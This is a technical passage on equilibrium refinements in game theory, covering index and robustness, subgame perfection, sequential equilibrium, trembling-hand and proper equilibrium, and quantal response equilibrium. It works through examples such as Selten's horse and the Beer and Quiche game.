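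The same rules apply to games. The indexes of all components sum to +1. A strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by switching, has index +1. Pahl (2026) explains in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria* that the standard method for other components is to change the payoffs slightly, so that the component breaks up into isolated equilibria with index +1 or −1, and add up those indexes. The sum can be any whole number.

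In the outside-option game, the equilibrium in which player 1 enters and picks L and player 2 picks l is strict, so its index is +1. The indices of a game's components sum to +1, so the component with Out has index 0. The three-option game has only one component, so that component has index +1.

### What small payoff changes do

A component is robust if, after every sufficiently small change in payoffs, the game still has an equilibrium close to that component. The changes apply to the payoff table and can differ between cells, even cells that come from the same ending of the tree.

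In the outside-option game, giving player 2 an extra 0.01 for planning l when player 1 stays out removes the entire rectangle and leaves only the strict equilibrium. Player 1 still never enters to pick R, because Out gives a higher payoff. Against both of player 1's remaining plans, l is now strictly better for player 2 than r. Player 2 therefore picks l, and player 1 enters and picks L.

If player 2 instead gets the extra 0.01 for planning r, two equilibria remain near the rectangle. In one, player 1 stays out and player 2 plans r for certain. This equilibrium is now strict, so its index is +1. In the other, player 1 enters and picks L with probability 1/101, and player 2 plans r with probability 1/3. Its index must be −1, because the indices over the whole game sum to +1. The indices of these two equilibria sum to 0, which matches the index of the component.

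If we change only the payoffs at the tree's terminal nodes, both cells for Out change together and player 2 stays indifferent. For example, lowering player 1's payoff for Out to 1.99 only moves the bound on q from 1/3 to about 0.337.

The three-option game behaves differently. If player 2 gets an extra 0.01 for planning Y when player 1 picks A, player 2 no longer plans X when A is certain, but in a nearby equilibrium player 1 picks C with probability 1/101 and player 2 picks X half the time. The difference comes from how player 2 responds to the deviation that tempts player 1 at the edge of the range. In the three-option game, if player 1 starts to pick C, player 2 prefers X, which makes C less attractive. In the outside-option game, player 2 prefers l if player 1 starts to enter and pick L, and this makes entering more attractive.

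A component with a nonzero index is robust in every finite game. Pahl notes that the converse fails in general, so a component with index 0 may survive all small changes to the original table. Pahl and Pimienta therefore use a more demanding test, which also covers small changes to every equivalent game. An equivalent game adds pure strategies that only duplicate mixtures the players already had. In the outside-option game, we could add a row for "toss a coin between Out and entering to pick L", with payoffs (2.5, 1.5) against l and (1, 1) against r. The row gives player 1 nothing new, but its payoffs can then change independently of the others.

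Pahl and Pimienta prove that, for two-player trees and almost all payoffs, a component passes this test if and only if its index is nonzero. Kohlberg and Mertens introduced the test under the name hyperstability. In the outside-option game, Out fails both this test and forward induction. Govindan and Wilson (2025) report that Pahl and Pimienta have extended the result to any number of players in a manuscript in preparation. Govindan and Wilson conjecture that the result does not hold for all finite games, so the restriction to almost all payoffs may be necessary.

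## Requiring the unreached choice to be optimal: subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium may depend on a reply that the off-path player would not want to carry out. Refinements of Nash equilibrium are stricter definitions that exclude some equilibria, and the oldest of them allow only replies that would be optimal if play reached them. How much of the supporting range this requirement leaves depends on the game. In some games no optimal reply lies in the range, so the requirement rules out the equilibrium outcome. In the outside-option game only two points of the range remain, and in the three-option game the whole range remains.

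### Subgame perfection

A subgame is a part of the tree that could be played as a game by itself. It starts at a decision node that is alone in its information set, includes everything that follows, and does not split any information set. The whole game is also a subgame. Selten proposed in 1965 that an equilibrium should be subgame perfect, meaning that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

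In the entry game, the incumbent's node after entry starts a subgame in which only the incumbent moves. The incumbent does better by accommodating, so subgame perfection requires the probability of a fight, f, to be 0. The firm stays out only if f is at least 2/3, so it enters in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The incumbent could announce beforehand that it will fight. But as van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium*, players in a noncooperative game cannot commit to such a plan, and the other player can foresee that they would abandon it. A threat that had to be carried out only one time in 51 would fail for the same reason.

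Subgame perfection removes one of the two equilibrium outcomes of Bagwell's game, the one in which player 1 picks B. That outcome depends on player 2 answering T with r at least half the time, but player 2 prefers l there. The outcome in which player 1 picks T survives. Player 2 would never answer B with a, so the probability of a, which could be anywhere in [0, 1/2] in a Nash equilibrium, must now be 0.

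The requirement can also determine a player's reply without removing an unattractive outcome. If player 3 in the box game prefers to pay out 100 each, subgame perfection requires player 3 to plan to do so, but it does not rule out the equilibrium in which players 1 and 2 both vote no.

When every information set holds a single node, we can find the subgame-perfect equilibria by backward induction. We start with the last decisions, replace each with the result that is best for the player making it, and work towards the root. For almost all payoffs this gives exactly one equilibrium, so subgame perfection leaves no off-path probability free.

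Selten himself found some results of this procedure hard to accept. In his chain-store game of 1978, a shop owner faces a possible entrant in each of finitely many towns, one after another, and each entrant knows what happened in the earlier towns. In the last town the owner has nobody left to deter, and so accommodates the entrant. A fight in the second-to-last town would then deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Yet van Damme notes that people who accept this logic still expect the owner to fight early entrants to scare off later ones.

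Backward induction assumes that players keep trusting each other's rationality even after a move that no rational player would make. Philip Reny objected that such a move refutes the assumption that everyone's rationality is common knowledge. Robert Aumann disagreed and proved in 1995 that, when players can see all earlier moves, common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction.

### Information sets that start no subgame

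In the three-option game, player 2's information set contains two nodes. A subgame cannot split an information set, so none can start at either node. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. The same is true of Selten's horse, because a subgame starting at player 2's node would split player 3's information set.

Subgame perfection therefore lets through some replies that are clearly bad. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* gives an example in which player 1 can pick X, which ends the game with payoffs 2 and 6. Player 1 can also pick T or B, and player 2 then picks L or R without knowing which of the two it was:

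- T, then L: 0, 1
- T, then R: 3, 2
- B, then L: −1, 3
- B, then R: 1, 5

R gives player 2 more than L at both nodes. X together with L is still a Nash equilibrium, because if player 2 plays L, player 1 does worse with T or B than with X. It is also subgame perfect, because neither of player 2's nodes starts a subgame.

### Beliefs and consistency

Kreps and Wilson extended the requirement of optimality to every information set by adding beliefs. A belief is the set of probabilities that a player assigns to the nodes of an information set if play reaches it. An assessment is a strategy profile together with a belief for every information set. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is sequentially rational and consistent.

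Sequential rationality requires that, at every information set, the player's strategy from there on maximises expected payoff, given the player's belief and the other players' strategies. In the MIT example, suppose player 2 believes that player 1 picked T with probability μ. L then gives player 2 an expected payoff of μ + 3(1 − μ), and R gives 2μ + 5(1 − μ). R's payoff is higher by 2 − μ, which is positive for every μ, so player 2 must plan R. Player 1 then gets 3 from T, and X is no longer a best response.

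Consistency requires the beliefs to fit the strategies. If play reaches an information set with positive probability, Bayes' rule gives the belief at each node by dividing the probability of reaching that node by the probability of reaching the set. At an unreached set this would mean dividing zero by zero. Kreps and Wilson therefore considered fully mixed strategies, which give every available move a positive probability. Under such strategies play can reach every information set, so Bayes' rule gives a belief everywhere. An assessment is consistent if at least one sequence of fully mixed strategies converges to the players' strategies while the beliefs calculated from that sequence converge to the players' beliefs.

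Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium keeps sequential rationality but replaces consistency with a looser condition. In Graham's definition, beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule whenever possible, and at an unreached information set a player may believe anything. Van Damme calls this concept perfect Bayesian equilibrium, while other authors use that name for stricter versions.

A second MIT game shows the difference. Player 1 can pick X, which gives the three players 2, 0 and 0, or pick E. After E, player 2 picks T or B, and player 3 then picks L or R without knowing player 2's choice:

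- T, then L: 1, 2, 1
- T, then R: 3, 3, 3
- B, then L: 0, 1, 2
- B, then R: 0, 1, 1

Suppose player 2 plans T, which gives player 2 more than B whether player 3 replies L or R. If player 3 would pick L with probability ℓ, player 1 expects 3 − 2ℓ from E, so X is optimal when ℓ is at least 1/2. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium permits every such ℓ, because player 3 may believe that player 2 picked T with probability 1/3. L and R are then each worth 5/3 to player 3, so every mixture is optimal.

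Consistency rules out this belief. Suppose player 1 picks E by mistake with probability ε₁, and player 2 picks B by mistake with probability ε₂. The probability of T, given that play has reached player 3, is then

ε₁(1 − ε₂)/ε₁ = 1 − ε₂,

which converges to 1 as the mistakes vanish. Player 3 must therefore be certain of T and pick R, and the range [1/2, 1] is emptied. Player 1's deviation gives player 3 no reason to doubt player 2's plan.

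Player 2's node starts a subgame here, and T with L is not an equilibrium of it, so a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium need not be subgame perfect. Every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect, and Kreps and Wilson proved that every finite game has at least one. According to *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025), they had to derive this from the existence of trembling-hand perfect equilibria, because their definition gives no method for constructing the sequence of fully mixed strategies it requires.

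When several players may have deviated, consistency also requires their mistakes to be independent. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, gives an example in which players 1 to 4 should all pick R, and player 5 then learns that exactly two of them picked L. Player 5 may believe that it was players 1 and 2 for certain, or give all six pairs the same probability. But player 5 may not give probability 1/2 to players 1 and 2 and 1/2 to players 3 and 4. If p₁₂ is the probability of the pair 1 and 2, and so on, independent mistakes imply

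p₁₂p₃₄ = p₁₃p₂₄ = p₁₄p₂₃.

If both of the suspected pairs have positive probability, then so must pairs such as 1 and 3.

It is harder to say why a rational player's beliefs should satisfy this definition. Kreps later wrote that it hid a lot of problems. Bonanno, in *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision*, calls consistency "purely technical" and derives it from a shared ranking of all possible histories by plausibility. An unplanned move makes a history less plausible, while a planned move leaves its plausibility unchanged. At an information set, a player considers possible only the most plausible histories that lead there. If B and C are equally implausible in the three-option game, player 2 considers both possible, but the ranking doesn't determine how likely each of them is.

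Sequential equilibrium can also be defined without beliefs. In finite games with perfect recall, the strategies in a sequential equilibrium are exactly the limits of fully mixed strategies that are nearly optimal at every information set, where the permitted shortfall goes to zero. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026) cite this result, due to Myerson and Reny, in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*.

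### Ranges that empty or shrink to points

The second family of equilibria of Selten's horse, in which player 1 picks L, requires player 2 to plan R with probability at least 1/3 at an unreached node. But player 3 replies to L with R, so player 2 would get 4 from L and 1 from R. Player 2's information set holds only one node, so player 2 knows where play is. Sequential rationality therefore requires player 2 to choose L with certainty, which rules out the whole family. The family survives subgame perfection only because player 2's node starts no subgame.

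The outside-option game does have a subgame, which starts when player 1 enters. In it, L with l pays 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, R with r pays 1 and 3, and the other combinations pay both players nothing. The subgame has three equilibria. In the first, the players choose L and l, and player 1 enters because entering is worth 3. In the second, they choose R and r, and player 1 stays out because entering is worth only 1. In the third, both players mix. If player 1 plays L with probability p, player 2 is indifferent when p = 3(1 − p), so p = 3/4. If player 2 plays r with probability q, player 1 is indifferent when 3(1 − q) = q, so q = 3/4. Entering is then worth 3/4 to player 1, who again stays out.

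Nash equilibrium allows Out with any p and any q from 1/3 to 1. Subgame perfection allows only two of these pairs: p = 0 with q = 1, and p = 3/4 with q = 3/4. Sequential equilibrium allows the same two, because player 2's belief about L and R must match player 1's plan for what to do after entering.

Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium removes that link, so it again allows the whole range of q. If q = 1/2, player 1 would choose L after entering, because L is worth 1.5 and R 0.5, but Out is still better than either. Player 2 may nevertheless believe that L has probability 3/4, which makes l and r equally good and q = 1/2 optimal. Under consistency, player 2 would have to be certain of L and choose l.

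### Why the whole range can survive

In the three-option game, let β be the probability that player 2 gives to B on learning that player 1 did not pick A. X gives player 2 0 after B and 1 after C, while Y gives 2 after B and 0 after C. The expected payoffs are therefore

- X: 1 − β
- Y: 2β

If β is below 1/3, X is the only optimal reply, so x is 1. If β is above 1/3, Y is the only optimal reply, and player 1 would leave A for C. If β is exactly 1/3, both replies give player 2 an expected payoff of 2/3, so every x from 0 to 1 is sequentially rational for player 2, and every x in [1/2, 1] also keeps player 1 at A.

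We still have to check that the belief is consistent. Suppose player 1 picks B with probability ε, C with probability 2ε, and A otherwise. Bayes' rule gives

β = ε/(ε + 2ε) = 1/3

for every positive ε, so β stays at 1/3 as ε goes to zero and player 1's strategy converges to A. Every x in the supporting range is therefore part of a sequential equilibrium.

Other mistakes can produce any other belief. For a belief β that player 1 chose B, with β strictly between 0 and 1, player 1 picks B with probability βε and C with probability (1 − β)ε. The belief is 0 if B has probability ε² and C has probability ε, because B becomes negligible compared with C as ε goes to 0. Swapping these two probabilities gives a belief of 1. If player 2's strategy is pure, we also give the other reply a small, vanishing probability, which does not affect the belief.

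The first family of equilibria of Selten's horse survives in the same way. Players 1 and 2 both pick R, and player 3 would pick R with a probability p3 of at most 1/4. Let β now be the probability that player 3, if reached, assigns to player 1 having deviated, so that 1 − β is the probability that player 2 did. Player 3 then expects 2β from R and 1 − β from L. At β = 1/3 player 3 is indifferent, so every p3 from 0 to 1/4 is optimal.

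For the mistakes, let player 1 pick L with probability ε and player 2 pick L with probability 2ε. Play reaches player 3 through player 1's mistake with probability ε, and through player 2's with probability (1 − ε)2ε, so

β = ε/(ε + (1 − ε)2ε) = 1/(3 − 2ε).

This converges to 1/3. In Graham's version of the horse, which has different payoffs, player 3 is indifferent at a belief of 2/5 instead.

The same calculation works whenever the off-path player has two replies and two nodes. Suppose one reply is better by g at the first node and worse by h at the second. The player is indifferent if they believe that play is at the first node with probability h/(g + h). If this belief is consistent, the whole supporting range survives, because the player's payoffs determine only which belief is needed. For example, if player 2 got 200 instead of 2 from Y after B in the three-option game, the required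 belief in B would fall from 1/3 to 1/201, but x could still be anything from 1/2 to 1. If one reply is better at both nodes, no belief makes the player indifferent, and only that reply can remain.

A sequential equilibrium requires the planned mixture to be optimal under at least one consistent belief. If such a belief makes the player indifferent between the available moves, every mixture of them is optimal. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) gives a case with three nodes, to which a player assigns probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. Both available moves then have an expected payoff of 2, so either move, or any mixture of the two, is optimal. Milchtaich proposes requiring a reply to be optimal under every consistent belief, but no x satisfies this condition in the three-option game.

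Such beliefs also appear in games where one player has private information. In MIT OpenCourseWare's "Beer and Quiche" game, player 1 is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only player 1 knows which. Player 1 orders breakfast, and player 2 sees the order and decides whether to fight. The strong type prefers beer and the weak type prefers quiche. Having the preferred breakfast is worth 1 to player 1, and avoiding a fight is worth 2. Player 2 gets 1 for fighting the weak type or leaving the strong type alone, and 0 otherwise.

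In one equilibrium outcome, both types order beer and player 2 doesn't fight, so the weak type gets 2. If player 2 would fight after quiche with probability f, the weak type would get 3 − 2f from switching, so f must be at least 1/2. The strong type gets 3 from beer and has no reason to switch. Player 2 is indifferent about fighting after quiche if she believes the two types are then equally likely. Since strong players are nine times as common, this belief requires the weak type to be nine times as likely to order quiche by mistake. Such mistakes make the belief consistent, so every f from 1/2 to 1 is possible in a sequential equilibrium.

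In another sequential equilibrium outcome, both types order quiche. The strong type then gets 2 and would order beer if the probability of a fight after beer were below 1/2. To justify a fight, player 2 must believe that anyone who orders beer is at least as likely to be weak as strong, even though beer is the strong type's favourite. The definition permits this belief because consistency depends on the structure of the tree, not on what players would gain by deviating.

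The three-option game requires a similar belief, because x can lie strictly between 1/2 and 1 only if player 2 assigns probability 1/3 to player 1 having picked B, which A strictly dominates. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a player's off-path belief assigns probability 1 to another player having made a strictly dominated choice. The paper excludes such beliefs by a separate condition. In the three-option game, if player 2 can't believe that player 1 picked B, then β is 0 and only x = 1 remains.

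Observing equilibrium play would not help us choose between these beliefs. Siniscalchi (2022), in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, points out that observing on-path behaviour does not let us test sequential rationality's assumptions about off-path actions and beliefs. In the three-option game, we would see player 1 pick A whether x was 0.6 or 1.

### One decision drawn as two

In the three-option game, player 1 chooses between A, B and C in a single move. We could also draw this choice as two moves, in which player 1 first decides between A and "not A", then picks B or C after "not A". Player 2 still learns only that player 1 did not pick A. The possible endings and payoffs are the same, and the only change to the table is a duplicate of row A.

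The node after "not A" now starts a subgame, which is the three-option game without option A. Its only equilibrium is the mixed one with x = 2/3, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2, so player 1 still picks A. But subgame perfection requires x to be exactly 2/3, rather than anywhere in the range [1/2, 1].

Sequential equilibrium gives the same answer for the new tree, because player 1's strategy now includes a plan for choosing between B and C, and player 2's belief must match that plan. In the original tree, player 1's strategy gives both B and C probability zero, so the belief depends only on how likely player 1 is to play B by mistake relative to C, which the definition does not restrict.

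Merging two moves into one has the opposite effect. If player 1 in the outside-option game chooses between Out, L and R in a single move, player 2 may believe that L has probability 3/4 and be indifferent between l and r. Each value of q from 1/3 to 1 is then part of some sequential equilibrium, whereas only 3/4 and 1 are when the moves are separate.

Van Damme gives a related example in which player 1 either takes a sure payoff of 2 or enters a two-by-two game whose only equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 3. In the tree, subgame perfection requires player 1 to enter. But if both players choose their complete plans simultaneously, as in the table, staying out is also subgame perfect, because the simultaneous game has no smaller subgames. Van Damme observes that the change seems inessential, since player 2 is indifferent whenever player 1 stays out. If we regard the two descriptions as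 the same game, we need another reason to prefer one set of equilibria over the other.

### Beliefs that conflict with the assumed future play

Kreps and Wilson called a belief structurally consistent if a player who reaches an unexpected information set can derive it by Bayes' rule, supposing that the others had been using some other strategies all along. They claimed that all consistent beliefs have this property. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed by example that the claim is false. They also found that, even when a belief is structurally consistent, the strategies that explain it may contradict the assumption that nobody will deviate again.

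This second problem arises in a game with three players, for which Milchtaich gives the payoffs in a 2023 version of the same paper. A coin toss decides whether the players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1. None of them learns the result, so players 1 and 3 cannot tell whether they are moving first or last. The first mover can quit, which gives the three players 1, 0 and 1, or proceed, which brings play to player 2. Player 2 then has three options:

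- L gives the players 3, 0 and 3 if player 1 moved first, and 0, 3 and 0 if player 3 did.
- R gives the same payoffs the other way round.
- P passes the move to the remaining player, who can quit or proceed. The payoffs are 0, 2 and 0 in either case.

In every Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 3 quit for certain and player 2 never moves. Player 1 gets 1 from quitting and would expect 3 times the probability of L from proceeding, so player 2 can choose L with probability at most 1/3. For player 3 to quit, the probability of R must also be at most 1/3. Player 2 must therefore choose P with probability at least 1/3, so P has to be an optimal reply.

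Let p be player 2's belief that player 1 moved first. P gives player 2 a certain payoff of 2, while R has an expected payoff of 3p and L has an expected payoff of 3(1 − p). P is therefore optimal only if p is between 1/3 and 2/3. Player 2 may mix P with L if p = 1/3, and P with R if p = 2/3, but no belief makes all three optimal. The mixtures that keep players 1 and 3 from proceeding form a square, in which L and R each have any probability from 0 to 1/3. Sequential equilibrium allows only the two sides of the square on which L or R has probability zero, which meet where player 2 plays P for certain.

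The beliefs are consistent. If players 1 and 3 each proceed by mistake with probability ε, player 2 considers both orders equally likely, and the probability that the last player also proceeds goes to zero with ε. But any single alternative strategy profile that explains this belief also changes what happens next. Both orders are possible only if players 1 and 3 both proceed with positive probability, and since neither knows whether they are moving first or last, each would also proceed with positive probability when moving last. Under sequential rationality, however, player 2 evaluates P on the assumption that the last player will quit. The contradiction does not affect player 2's payoff here, because P pays 2 either way, but player 2 still cannot derive the belief about the past and the forecast of the future from the same strategies.

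Van Damme attributes the problem to structural consistency rather than to sequential equilibrium. In his view, rational players who could foresee the play would have no reason to reassess it halfway through. And if player 2 believed that the others were using different strategies, player 2 should choose a best reply to those strategies instead of the original ones.

Kreps and Ramey showed that the difficulty disappears if a belief can be an average of several explanations. Player 2 could think that either only player 1 or only player 3 was inclined to proceed, with equal probability. But under this belief the two players' strategies are correlated, although they choose independently. Kreps and Ramey asked why, if we allow this correlation, we should exclude others that seem just as reasonable. In Milchtaich's example with five players, the suspicion that either players 1 and 2 or players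 3 and 4 deviated is also an average of two simple explanations, but consistency rules it out.

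## Letting players make mistakes: trembling-hand perfection and its variants

Sequential equilibrium uses mistakes only to generate beliefs. Once player 2 has a belief, everyone chooses as if nobody will make another mistake. In Selten's older concept, trembling-hand perfection, players choose their best strategies knowing that anyone may make an unintended move. Play can then reach every information set, so the player who moves there always has something at stake, however little. How much of the supporting range remains depends on which mistakes are more likely.

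### Selten's perturbed game

Selten conceded that he had called his earlier concept "perfect" too soon, renamed it subgame perfection, and gave the old name to a stricter definition. The new definition gives every move in the tree a small positive minimum probability, with the minimums at any one information set adding up to less than 1. Players in this perturbed game may choose any strategies that respect the minimums, and in equilibrium a move that is not a best reply gets only its minimum probability. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the original game is a limit of such equilibria along at least one sequence of minimums that goes to zero.

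Van Damme describes the minimum probabilities as the result of "momentary insanity". At each information set there is a small chance that the player loses control and some unspecified psychological mechanism determines the move. These lapses are independent of each other and of what the player meant to do. Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has at least one perfect equilibrium.

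When a player has several information sets, mistakes can be modelled in two ways. In Selten's main definition, extensive-form perfect equilibrium, the player trembles independently at each information set, as if a separate agent with the same payoffs moved there. Applying the definition to the payoff table instead gives normal-form perfect equilibrium, in which a tremble replaces the player's whole plan with another. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) notes that neither set of equilibria contains the other. In the three-option game, each player has only one information set, so a plan is a single move and the two definitions agree.

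### Trembles in the three-option game

Let η_B and η_C be the minimum probabilities of B and C. A strictly dominates B, so player 1 never picks B more often than the minimum, and b = η_B. Player 2's expected payoff is still 2b + (c − 2b)x. The better reply is now X if C is more than twice as likely as B, and Y if C is less than twice as likely.

Suppose first that C's tremble is twice B's. If player 1 picks C only by mistake, then c = 2b and player 2 is indifferent, so any x allowed by player 2's own minimums is a best reply. As long as x is at least 1/2, player 1 has no reason to pick C more often. As the trembles vanish, these equilibria converge to A with any x from 1/2 to 1, so every point of the supporting range is perfect.

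Now suppose that all trembles have the same size η. If player 1 picked C only by mistake, B and C would be equally likely and player 2 would choose Y as often as possible. C would then pay player 1 almost 6, so player 1 would pick it on purpose and let it pass for a mistake. But if C became more than twice as likely as B, player 2 would switch to X and C would pay almost nothing. The perturbed game therefore has only one equilibrium, with c = 2η. Player 1 picks C by mistake with probability η and deliberately with another η, which requires C to be exactly as good as A:

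6(1 − x) = 3, so x = 1/2.

As η goes to zero, player 1's strategy converges to A, while x stays at 1/2. Van Damme writes that John Harsanyi and Selten based uniformly perfect equilibrium on this assumption that all mistakes are equally likely.

The same reasoning covers every other ratio of the two trembles:

- If C's tremble is less than twice B's, player 1 makes up the difference deliberately and x is 1/2.
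- If C's tremble is more than twice B's, player 2 prefers X and x converges to 1.
- If it is exactly twice B's, x can be anything from 1/2 to 1.

A value such as x = 0.7 is therefore perfect only because the definition lets us choose the trembles, and the ratio has to be exactly 2. With a ratio of 1.99 the limit is 1/2, and with 2.01 it is 1. No single x is the limit for every choice of trembles, though player 1 picks A in the limit in all of these cases.

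Weak dominance gives a quicker proof that the whole range is perfect. A strategy is weakly dominated if another one is never worse and sometimes better. Van Damme reports that, in a two-player game written as a table, an equilibrium is perfect if and only if neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. No strategy weakly dominates A or any mixture of X and Y, since playing X more often helps player 2 against C and hurts player 2 against B.

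Trembles affect Selten's horse much as they affect the three-option game. In the equilibria where players 1 and 2 both pick R, player 3 is indifferent if player 2's mistake is about twice as likely as player 1's, and then every p3 from 0 to 1/4 is perfect. If all trembles are equal, player 3 prefers R unless player 2 sometimes picks L on purpose. Player 2 will do that only if 4p3 = 1, so equal trembles again select an endpoint of the range, p3 = 1/4.

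### When costlier mistakes are rarer

Perfection lets the analyst choose the trembles, including ones that seem implausible. Van Damme illustrates the problem with a game in which player 1 can take a sure payoff of 2 or pick T, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3 if player 2 replies l and 1 if player 2 replies r. After T, player 2 gets 1 from l and 0 from r. Player 2 is indifferent if player 1 takes the sure payoff. If there is any chance that player 1 picks T, l is player 2's better reply, so player 1 picks T in the only perfect equilibrium.

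Adding a strictly dominated move can create a new perfect outcome. Suppose player 1 also has a third move, D, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can't tell D from T, and after D gets 1 from l and 2 from r. Player 1 should never pick D. But if D is a more likely mistake than T, player 2 prefers r, and taking the sure 2 becomes part of a perfect equilibrium.

Adding a dominated move can also enlarge the set of supporting probabilities. Without B, any tremble towards C in the three-option game makes X the only best reply, so x = 1 is the only perfect value. Restoring B, which A strictly dominates, extends the set to [1/2, 1].

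Myerson, in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978), responded with proper equilibrium, in which worse mistakes are far less likely. A strategy profile is ε-proper if it gives every plan a positive probability and, whenever one of a player's plans gives a lower payoff than another, the worse plan is at most ε times as likely as the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero. Myerson showed that every finite game has one and that every proper equilibrium is perfect. In van Damme's example, D gives player 1 a lower payoff than T against both of player 2's replies, so D must be a much less likely mistake than T. Player 2 then replies l, and player 1 picks T.

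In the three-option game, proper equilibrium leaves only x = 2/3. Player 1 gets 2 from B and 6(1 − x) from C, and these payoffs are equal at x = 2/3. To rule out the other values of x, we take any ε below 1/2 and compare the two payoffs.

If x is above 2/3, C has a lower payoff than B, so c ≤ εb. C is then less than twice as likely as B, so player 2 gets more from Y than from X. By the definition, X can be at most ε times as likely as Y. That makes x less than 1/3, which contradicts the assumption.

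If x is below 2/3, B gives a lower payoff than C, so b ≤ εc. C is then more than twice as likely as B, so player 2 gets more from X than from Y. Y can therefore be at most ε times as likely as X, so x is at least 1/(1 + ε), which is more than 2/3, again a contradiction.

Only x = 2/3 remains, and it satisfies the definition. B and C each give player 1 one point less than A, so the definition doesn't restrict how often player 1 plays B relative to C. With c = εa and b = εa/2, C is twice as likely as B, player 2 is indifferent, and both mistakes are rare enough compared with A.

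The argument also rules out the ends of the range. At x = 1/2, player 1 loses nothing by choosing C and loses 1 by choosing B, so B must be much rarer than C, and player 2 should always choose X. At x = 1, player 1 loses 3 by choosing C but only 1 by choosing B, so player 2 should expect B and choose Y.

Subgame perfection also required the value 2/3 after we split player 1's decision into "A or not A" and then "B or C". The match is expected, because splitting the decision only duplicates row A of the table, and van Damme showed that a proper equilibrium of a table induces a sequential equilibrium outcome in every tree with that table. Properness therefore imposes sequential rationality without requiring us to choose between different trees for the same game.

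The outside-option game shows the same connection. When player 1 trembles over whole plans, every q from 1/3 to 1 is normal-form perfect together with Out, just as sequential equilibrium allowed every such q once we merged player 1's two moves. Under properness, the less profitable way of entering must be much the rarer mistake:

- If q is below 3/4, L pays player 1 more than R, so player 2 should expect L and choose l. But then q is close to 0, and player 1 enters.
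- If q is above 3/4, R pays more, so player 2 should expect R and choose r. The limit is q = 1.
- If q is exactly 3/4, the two mistakes are equally costly, and L can be three times as likely as R, which makes player 2 indifferent.

The proper equilibria with Out therefore have q = 3/4 or q = 1, the same values that subgame perfection allows in the tree.

A drawback of properness is that the payoff from a move nobody intends to make can determine which equilibrium it selects. Suppose B gave player 1 a payoff of w instead of 2. For any w between 0 and 3, A would still dominate B and the Nash range would still be [1/2, 1], but the proper value would be x = 1 − w/6. It would be 5/6 if w were 1 and 0.55 if w were 2.7. The definition also ignores how much worse one mistake is than another. A mistake that loses 1.001 points must become infinitely rarer than one that loses 1 point, although real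 players would probably take no more care to avoid it.

Properness doesn't always narrow the range either. It compares only mistakes by the same player, but in Selten's horse player 3 has to weigh a mistake by player 1 against a mistake by player 2. The definition makes both mistakes rare but doesn't restrict the ratio of their probabilities, so every p3 from 0 to 1/4 is proper.

### Errors that depend on payoffs

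Quantal response equilibrium derives mistakes from a model of how people choose, instead of imposing a minimum probability on each move. Players choose better moves more often, but not always, and they expect others to do the same. In the common logit version, the ratio between the probabilities of two moves is exp(λd), where d is the difference between their expected payoffs and λ measures how sensitive players are to payoffs. At λ = 0, players choose every move with equal probability. As λ grows to infinity, errors disappear and the limits of these equilibria are Nash equilibria.

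For the three-option game, the limit depends on how we measure player 2's payoff difference. If player 2 chooses a plan before the game starts, the payoffs of X and Y are weighted by the probability that play reaches the information set. X then has an expected payoff of c and Y of 2b, so

x/(1 − x) = exp(λ(c − 2b)).

The probabilities b and c follow from player 1's payoffs of 3, 2 and 6(1 − x) from A, B and C. Suppose x stayed above 1/2 by some fixed amount as λ grew. B and C would then each yield less than A by a fixed amount, so b and c would shrink exponentially in λ. That would send λ(c − 2b) to zero and x to 1/2, which contradicts the assumption. If x stayed below 1/2 by a fixed amount, player 1 would nearly always pick C and player 2 would respond with X, which is also a contradiction. The limit is therefore x = 1/2.

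At λ = 10, x is about 0.56, and player 1 picks C about 2.5 per cent of the time and B about 0.004 per cent of the time. At λ = 100, x is about 0.513. Player 2 knows that any move other than A is almost certainly C, against which X is better, but still randomises almost evenly because the choice so rarely makes a difference. With equal trembles, player 2 is instead exactly indifferent, and x must be 1/2 to keep player 1 indifferent between A and C.

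McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, instead let each player respond at the information set itself, as if play had already reached it. Write β again for the probability of B given that player 1 did not pick A. Then

x/(1 − x) = exp(λ(1 − 3β)) and c/b = exp(λ(4 − 6x)).

If x stayed above 2/3 by a fixed amount, C would become negligible compared with B, β would go to 1, and player 2 would choose Y. If x stayed below 2/3 by a fixed amount, B would become negligible compared with C, and player 2 would choose X. Each choice contradicts the assumption about x that led to it, so x converges to 2/3 as λ grows. At λ = 10, x is about 0.65, and at λ = 100 it is about 0.6655, while the ratio of C to B falls from about 2.2 towards 2.

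This version gives the same answer as proper equilibrium because in both, the probability of an error depends on how much it reduces the player's payoff. If one mistake reduces the payoff more than another by any fixed amount, its probability relative to the other goes to zero as λ grows. Player 2's errors don't behave this way in the version with weighted payoffs, because the payoff lost by choosing Y instead of X goes to zero along with the probability that player 2 has to choose.

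Changing the payoff from A separates the two assumptions that both gave 1/2:

| Player 1's payoff from A | Supporting range | Equal trembles | Logit, payoffs weighted by the chance of being reached | Logit at the information set, and proper equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | [7/12, 1] | 7/12 | 7/12 | 2/3 |
| 3 | [1/2, 1] | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 4.5 | [1/4, 1] | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

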